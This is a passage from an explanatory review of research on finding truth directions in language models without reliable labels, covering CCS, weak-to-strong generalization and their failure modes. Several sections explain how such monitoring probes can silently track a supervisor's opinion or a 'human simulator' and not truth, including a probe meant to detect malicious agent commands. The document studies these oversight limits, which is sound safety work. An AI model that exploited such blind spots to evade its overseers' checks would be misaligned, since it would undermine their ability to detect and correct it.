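A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion about the text being classified. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice identified the topic of each text correctly, except that she gave wrong answers for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answer. The same probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed altogether. This experiment is the most realistic of the three, but its result is the weakest because the other unsupervised methods remained accurate, and so did T5-FLAN-XXL.

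The last experiment, which planted no distracting feature, used TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The methods were more accurate when the prompt said to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. The instruction may, however, change what the model works out before the probe reads its hidden state. Even so, someone without labels couldn't tell which prompt gave the better probe.

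A search without labels can therefore fail to return a truth direction even if one exists. In the "Banana" experiment, a plot of the first three principal components still separated the reviews by sentiment, though less prominently than by the planted word. Logistic regression with labels also remained accurate, but the researchers scored it on its training data, which is weak evidence when hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

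They offer their experiments as sanity checks for future methods. A researcher should add a feature that isn't knowledge to the prompts, then measure how well the method predicts both that feature and the truth. Without the score for the added feature, a method that found this feature but scored 50% on the truth could seem to have found nothing. If the added feature affects only some questions, as with Alice and companies, the researcher should use the unaffected questions to decide which end of the direction means "true". Otherwise a reversal on the affected questions could go unnoticed.

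### Replies and repairs

Burns had already proposed a way around this problem in 2022. If a model has only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. They also doubt that further logical rules would help, since a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

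Nobody in this exchange had counted the features, but choosing between even two would be difficult. On questions that people can't answer, a feature for human opinion might be close to neutral while one for the model's own view is strongly positive or negative. That would distinguish them, but not where people are confidently wrong, as in the tampered camera example.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) changes the normalisation instead. It sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, s in the formula above is always +1 within it. The term y·s·v is then the same for every "Yes" version in the cluster, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. The truth term remains as long as the cluster contains some questions with each answer. The method depends on the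 clusters matching the unwanted feature.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the CCS training with a standard matrix calculation that returns a set of directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues roughly indicate how well the dataset isolates a single feature. A researcher could use them to detect that the data contains another prominent feature besides truth, but not to identify which direction is truth.

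### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 base models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a study from Anthropic and the MATS research programme. Some methods used no labels: CCS, principal component analysis, and a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers. Others were easy-to-hard methods, which train on easy questions with reliable labels in the hope that the result extends to hard ones. The easy questions were Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements.

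The first challenge was to add a prominent feature other than truth. The 8-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most salient of the three features.

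Two other datasets contained competing features that had not been planted. One was a set of political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even with prompts about accuracy, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other was a set of comments from news sites. With prompts about whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' predictions matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for explicitness. The easy-to-hard probe failed the same way on both datasets, so correct labels on number comparisons weren't enough to fix the problem.

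Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the maths problems with the professor, but it didn't noticeably improve either CCS or principal component analysis.

### Unbalanced data

The second challenge was unbalanced data. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, which takes labels, and real data may be very lopsided. A collection of computer commands, for example, will be mostly harmless. The formula above shows why this could matter. If a share π of the questions have the answer "yes", normalisation removes the average of t, and the variance that remains in t is

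4π(1 − π)

This is 1 when the answers are evenly split, 0.04 when 99% are "yes", and 0 when all are "yes". As the answers become less balanced, the truth signal shrinks while unrelated features keep their full size.

The results on maths only partly matched this prediction. CCS and principal component analysis did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, but as well as before or better when trained only on incorrect ones. Perhaps some wrong solutions look more wrong than others, which would leave some variation along the truth direction even when all the solutions are incorrect.

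The more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use the training sequences, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model with balanced data.

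The 0.87 is strikingly high for a direction learned from sentences about which number is larger. However, the safe and malicious sequences also differ in who wrote them. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so part of any method's score could come from detecting that model's style.

### Questions with no right answer

The third challenge was questions that the model can't settle. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from within the maths set:

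relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G is the set of maths scores, P is the set of political scores, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. If the maths scores are split equally between +1 and −1 and the political scores are all 0, the result is 1. If the political scores are also split equally between +1 and −1, the result is 0.5. The result can also be low because a method gives the two subjects different average scores. With the same maths scores, if every political claim scores 2, the result is 0.33, even though the method doesn't distinguish among the political claims.

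Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains that some unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics. The repeated-relabelling method had marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that few real datasets would mix two such different subjects, so the first kind of failure may be less common in practice than the second.

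### Two hopes

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was ensembling, which combines many directions in the hope that at least one tracks truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In one version, they weighted each direction in proportion to e^(10 × AUROC), using its AUROC on the easy questions. A direction that scores 0.9 on number comparisons therefore counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6.

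Only ensembles of principal components tracked accuracy rather than political leaning on the political statements. But they didn't avoid toxicity on the news comments, and the weighted version was less accurate than other methods on the maths in the mixed dataset.

The second remedy, which also helped only sometimes, was to train one probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones. CCS was meant to find the prominent concepts in the hard questions, and the labels were meant to rule out the wrong concepts.

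The earlier example of two features that agree in training suggests why. The easy questions are number comparisons that don't mention a professor, so giving weight to the professor's opinion doesn't raise a probe's loss on them, and it still lowers the CCS loss on the hard questions. Adding easy questions on which the professor is wrong would penalize such a probe, but a researcher would first have to know that the professor's opinion was a problem.

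Canavan and colleagues warn that methods for finding the truth direction without labels could fail without anyone noticing, because they are most useful on questions where nobody has the right answers to check them against. Someone who used one to look for illegal AI behaviour that people couldn't recognise might learn only after a serious failure that it was tracking something other than truth.

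## Can flawed labels pick out the intended concept?

A developer who can't find the truth direction without labels can fall back on labels that are sometimes wrong. Burns and colleagues tested how far such labels go in the weak-to-strong experiments they ran at OpenAI in 2023. (The team shared its first author with the one behind CCS but was otherwise different.) They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. A second copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, gave the ceiling. Their measure of success was

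performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50%, while a student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover 0%.

On 22 text-classification tasks, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students did worst at reward modelling, where they had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred and usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

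Somerstep and colleagues object that this measure ignores how good the larger model was before fine-tuning. If the larger model in the example above had already been 75% accurate, training on the weak labels would have lowered its accuracy by five points, yet the recovery would still be 50%. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

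### What the probes on correct labels show

One of the OpenAI experiments bears directly on linear directions. On a subset of the text tasks, the researchers compared linear probes on the final layer's hidden states with fine-tuning:

| Training of the model | What gives the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | Probe fitted to correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Probe fitted to correct labels | 78% |
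| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The model itself | 82% |

The ten-point gap between the first and last rows means that the pretrained model did not represent these tasks fully linearly in its final layer. A probe on an earlier layer might have done better, since truth probes often work best in the middle of a model. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that training on flawed labels made the right answers easier to read off, closing 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning.

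But the probe in the middle row was trained on correct labels, so a developer with only weak labels could not have fitted it. Its 78% score shows that the intended concept was present in the model after training on weak labels, but doesn't show that the weak labels had selected that concept. The fine-tuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's, so the model contained information about the right answer that it had not been trained to use.

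Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier work on spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the intended concept and that a classifier relies on instead. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the most extreme version, every waterbird in the training photos had water behind it and every landbird had land. The classifier trained on these photos was only 38% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was at least 94% accurate on both kinds of bird, so it had learned to recognise the birds even though it relied mostly on the background.

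Their remedy was to retrain only the network's last layer, which amounts to fitting a linear probe, on a small set in which the cue no longer predicted the label. In a version where the background matched the bird 95% of the time, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 75% to 93%. Retraining also helped on a text task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "no" and "never" are an easy but unreliable cue. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66% to 75%.

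But these labels were all correct, and somebody had to know the cue to balance the data. The method can also fail when the cue is perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the intended concept. In one such dataset, a handwritten digit always revealed whether the photo below it showed a car or a truck, and the method recovered the harder distinction between the vehicles poorly. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious cues.

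### Making preference easier to find

Reward modelling is the closest of the three settings to how developers align chat models, so the 10% recovery there matters more than the better results in the other two. The evidence that base models have a direction for human preference is also weak. The low recovery is consistent with this, since flawed labels are unlikely to pick out a concept that isn't salient to the model.

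Burns and colleagues tried to make preference more salient to the student before training it on the weak labels. They first trained it to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, ignoring which answer people had picked. This followed an earlier finding that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews had come to represent sentiment clearly.

This extra step, called generative fine-tuning, improved recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that also had the step. Adding early stopping at the best moment brought recovery to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The researchers note that people or stronger models may have written some of the answers, so the student could have learned from the text itself what a good answer looks like.

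### Mistakes that a student can copy

How much a student recovers depends heavily on what kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. Random mistakes do the least harm. If the classes are balanced and a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the difference of means becomes

(1 − 2ε)(μ₁ − μ₀)

With 30% of the labels wrong, this vector is 40% of its original length but points the same way. The only drawback is that estimating it takes more examples.

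Systematic mistakes are different because the model may represent them too. Suppose each hidden state is t·u + s·v, with u and v at right angles. Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is the supervisor's verdict, coded the same way. The labels are the verdicts, which are right 80% of the time for true and false statements alike. The average of t among statements labelled true is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the difference of means is 2(0.6u + v). A true statement that the supervisor rejects has t = 1 and s = −1, and its score is

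2(0.6|u|² − |v|²)

If u has length 2 and v has length 1, the score is 2.8, and the probe correctly classifies the statement as true, even though every such statement in its training data was labeled false. If both have length 1, the score is −0.8, and the probe wrongly classifies the statement as false, as the supervisor did. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from how salient truth is compared with the supervisor's opinion.

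Longer training makes the result worse in this example. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights takes its first step along the difference of means, but it eventually turns towards v, the only direction that fits every label, and reproduces the supervisor's labels. Similarly, in the OpenAI experiments, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the text tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to recovery.

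Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of label errors directly, using one model's hidden states on a set of science questions. They trained a student probe on labels from a supervisor, a linear probe that could use only some of the entries in each hidden state. The student could use all of them, so it could copy the supervisor perfectly, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped them at random until they were just as inaccurate, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, which means that it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

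The same contrast appeared when they fine-tuned whole models. They added a line to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict, which made it trivial to copy, and average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. They repeated this with their most successful technique for text tasks, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when these contradict the labels. Recovery fell from about 80% to 5%.

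The researchers give this as the first of two reasons their main results may be too optimistic. In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, perhaps because they had not learned in pretraining to predict the mistakes of small language models. Future models will probably represent human judgment much more saliently, so v may be long in those models.

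The second reason is that the tasks, or something close to them, probably appeared in the pretraining text. Simple science questions and their answers are all over the internet. Knowledge that no person has ever written down may be harder to elicit. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label photos for two newer vision models whose pretraining had included no labels at all. They fitted linear probes to the newer models' hidden states using only AlexNet's labels:

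| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

In this experiment, flawed labels selected a direction that was better than the labels, without help from labelled examples in pretraining. But AlexNet's mistakes are unlikely to be salient to the newer models, so the experiment doesn't address the first worry.

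### Correct labels for easy questions only

Labels can also be flawed by covering too little. Mallen and colleagues tested this case with their "quirky" models, which make systematic errors only for Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions alone and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC.

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The 75% is an average of scores ranging from 92% for judging whether a review is positive to 40% for science questions. The method scored −103% on questions about capital cities, but this means little because the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were so close that small differences produced large percentages.

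Alice's labels matched both the correct answer and the model's output, so they could not determine which one a probe would follow. That depended largely on the layer. The researchers used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the kind of prompt it was trained on. This tended to select middle layers, where probes followed the correct answer. A developer could apply this rule without labels from Bob's prompts, but it relies on an observed tendency that might not hold in other models.

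The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's wrong answers and applying them to Alice's prompts. The model's output was correct on these prompts, but the probes did not switch to following it. This suggests that they had learned Bob's rule, and that a linear probe can learn the mistakes in its training labels when those mistakes are simple and consistent.

### Probes fitted to the flawed labels

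EleutherAI tested whether linear probes could recover the intended concept from flawed labels, using a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to label data for Llama 3 8B. A probe should find the concept and ignore many of the labelling mistakes if the concept is the easiest thing to read in Llama's hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen's labels beat Qwen itself on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Probes fitted to the same labels, using hidden states from the middle of Llama, did poorly on many of the datasets and only occasionally beat fine-tuning.

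The researchers then used the probes to clean the labels. In one version, they dropped the 10% of examples where the probe disagreed most strongly with the label. In another, they replaced the labels with the probe's predictions. Both did worse than fine-tuning on the original labels.

Burns and colleagues reported that linear probes trained on weak labels behave much like fine-tuned models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the OpenAI comparison also used linear probes for the supervisor and the ceiling, while EleutherAI compared its probes with fine-tuned models. A probe trained on weak labels can come fairly close to the best possible probe and still fall short of fine-tuning, particularly when the task isn't fully linear.

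EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. But its results varied so much between datasets that it recommends checking any such method against answers more reliable than the supervisor's.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether linear readability goes with weak-to-strong success. Yao, Wang and colleagues used hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students taken from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, and success appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. Success correlated robustly and positively with how well the model encoded concepts as linear directions.

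This supports the elicitation argument, but nearly every ability improves during pretraining, so almost any two will be correlated across snapshots. The result therefore doesn't show that linear structure causes the success. A developer also can't use it to predict which of a finished model's concepts weak labels will elicit. That would require measuring how readable many different concepts are in a single model and testing whether the more readable ones are recovered better.

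### What the proofs assume

Several groups have proved that weak labels can elicit a concept, and their assumptions show what has to be true for this to work. In the model that Yao and colleagues analyse, the student is a vector w of length 1 and the intended concept is another, v*. A random starting vector in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from v*, and from there the student learns essentially nothing, even with correct labels. If pretraining has already brought w close enough to v*, the loss L on the weak labels satisfies

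∇L · (w − v*) ≥ μ|w − v*|² − φ|w − v*|

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards v*, and φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance |w − v*| exceeds φ/μ, so training moves the student towards the concept until it is about that close. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.02, the distance is 0.04, or about 2 degrees. A more biased supervisor leaves the student further away. The proof guarantees this movement only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v* in the three cases the researchers worked out, though in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

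Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less about the student. Pretraining has only narrowed the concept down to a small subspace, and the student has to learn the direction within it from the weak labels. The number of examples this takes depends on the size of the subspace, not the full number of dimensions. But the proof assumes more about the supervisor, whose internal features must already point almost exactly at the right concept. The number of labels also matters. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 weakly labelled examples was about as accurate as its supervisor, while one with 2,000 was more accurate.

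Somerstep and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about training with weak labels. They treat a language model as a mixture of concepts, each of which would answer a question differently. The weak supervisor uses the right concept but applies it badly. In their example, a small model is told to answer as a pirate and asked which actor played Billy the Kid in a certain film. It names the wrong actor in convincing pirate speech. Fine-tuning a stronger model on such answers teaches it the mistakes along with the style, and the researchers prove that some of this error always remains in their setting.

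Their alternative, refinement, puts some of the weak answers in the strong model's prompt and has it write new answers in the same vein, which then become the training data. The model has to infer which concept the examples share. In the theory, the weight it gives to concept k after seeing questions x_j with weak answers y′_j is proportional to

α_k × exp(−Σ_j (y′_j − β_k·x_j)²)

where α_k is the concept's weight beforehand and β_k·x_j is the answer that concept k would give. The concept whose answers best match the examples wins, and its lead grows exponentially with their number. When the supervisor is biased, the rate depends on the square of its overlap with the right concept, so halving the overlap means that the model needs four times as many examples.

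Refinement worked well on the pirate task. With Llama-2-7B as the supervisor, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style on questions about misconceptions. When the researchers instead used ordinary fine-tuning to pass the weak answers through an intermediate model, it scored 3.8 and 8.4. On mathematics, refinement improved GPT-3.5 but did little for GPT-4o-mini. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a follow-up by Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), shows that in a more general version of the theory, refinement also leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the model keeps giving some weight to the wrong concepts.

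The proof for refinement assumes that the strong model already has the right concept, that the concepts are all at right angles, and that the supervisor's answers don't overlap with any of the wrong concepts. The last assumption is reasonable for pirate speech, because a small model's factual errors don't resemble another style that the strong model has learned. It fails for the human simulator, the concept of "what this supervisor would say". If that concept is in the mixture, it matches the weak answers better than the truth does, and by the formula above, each further example increases the probability the model assigns to it.
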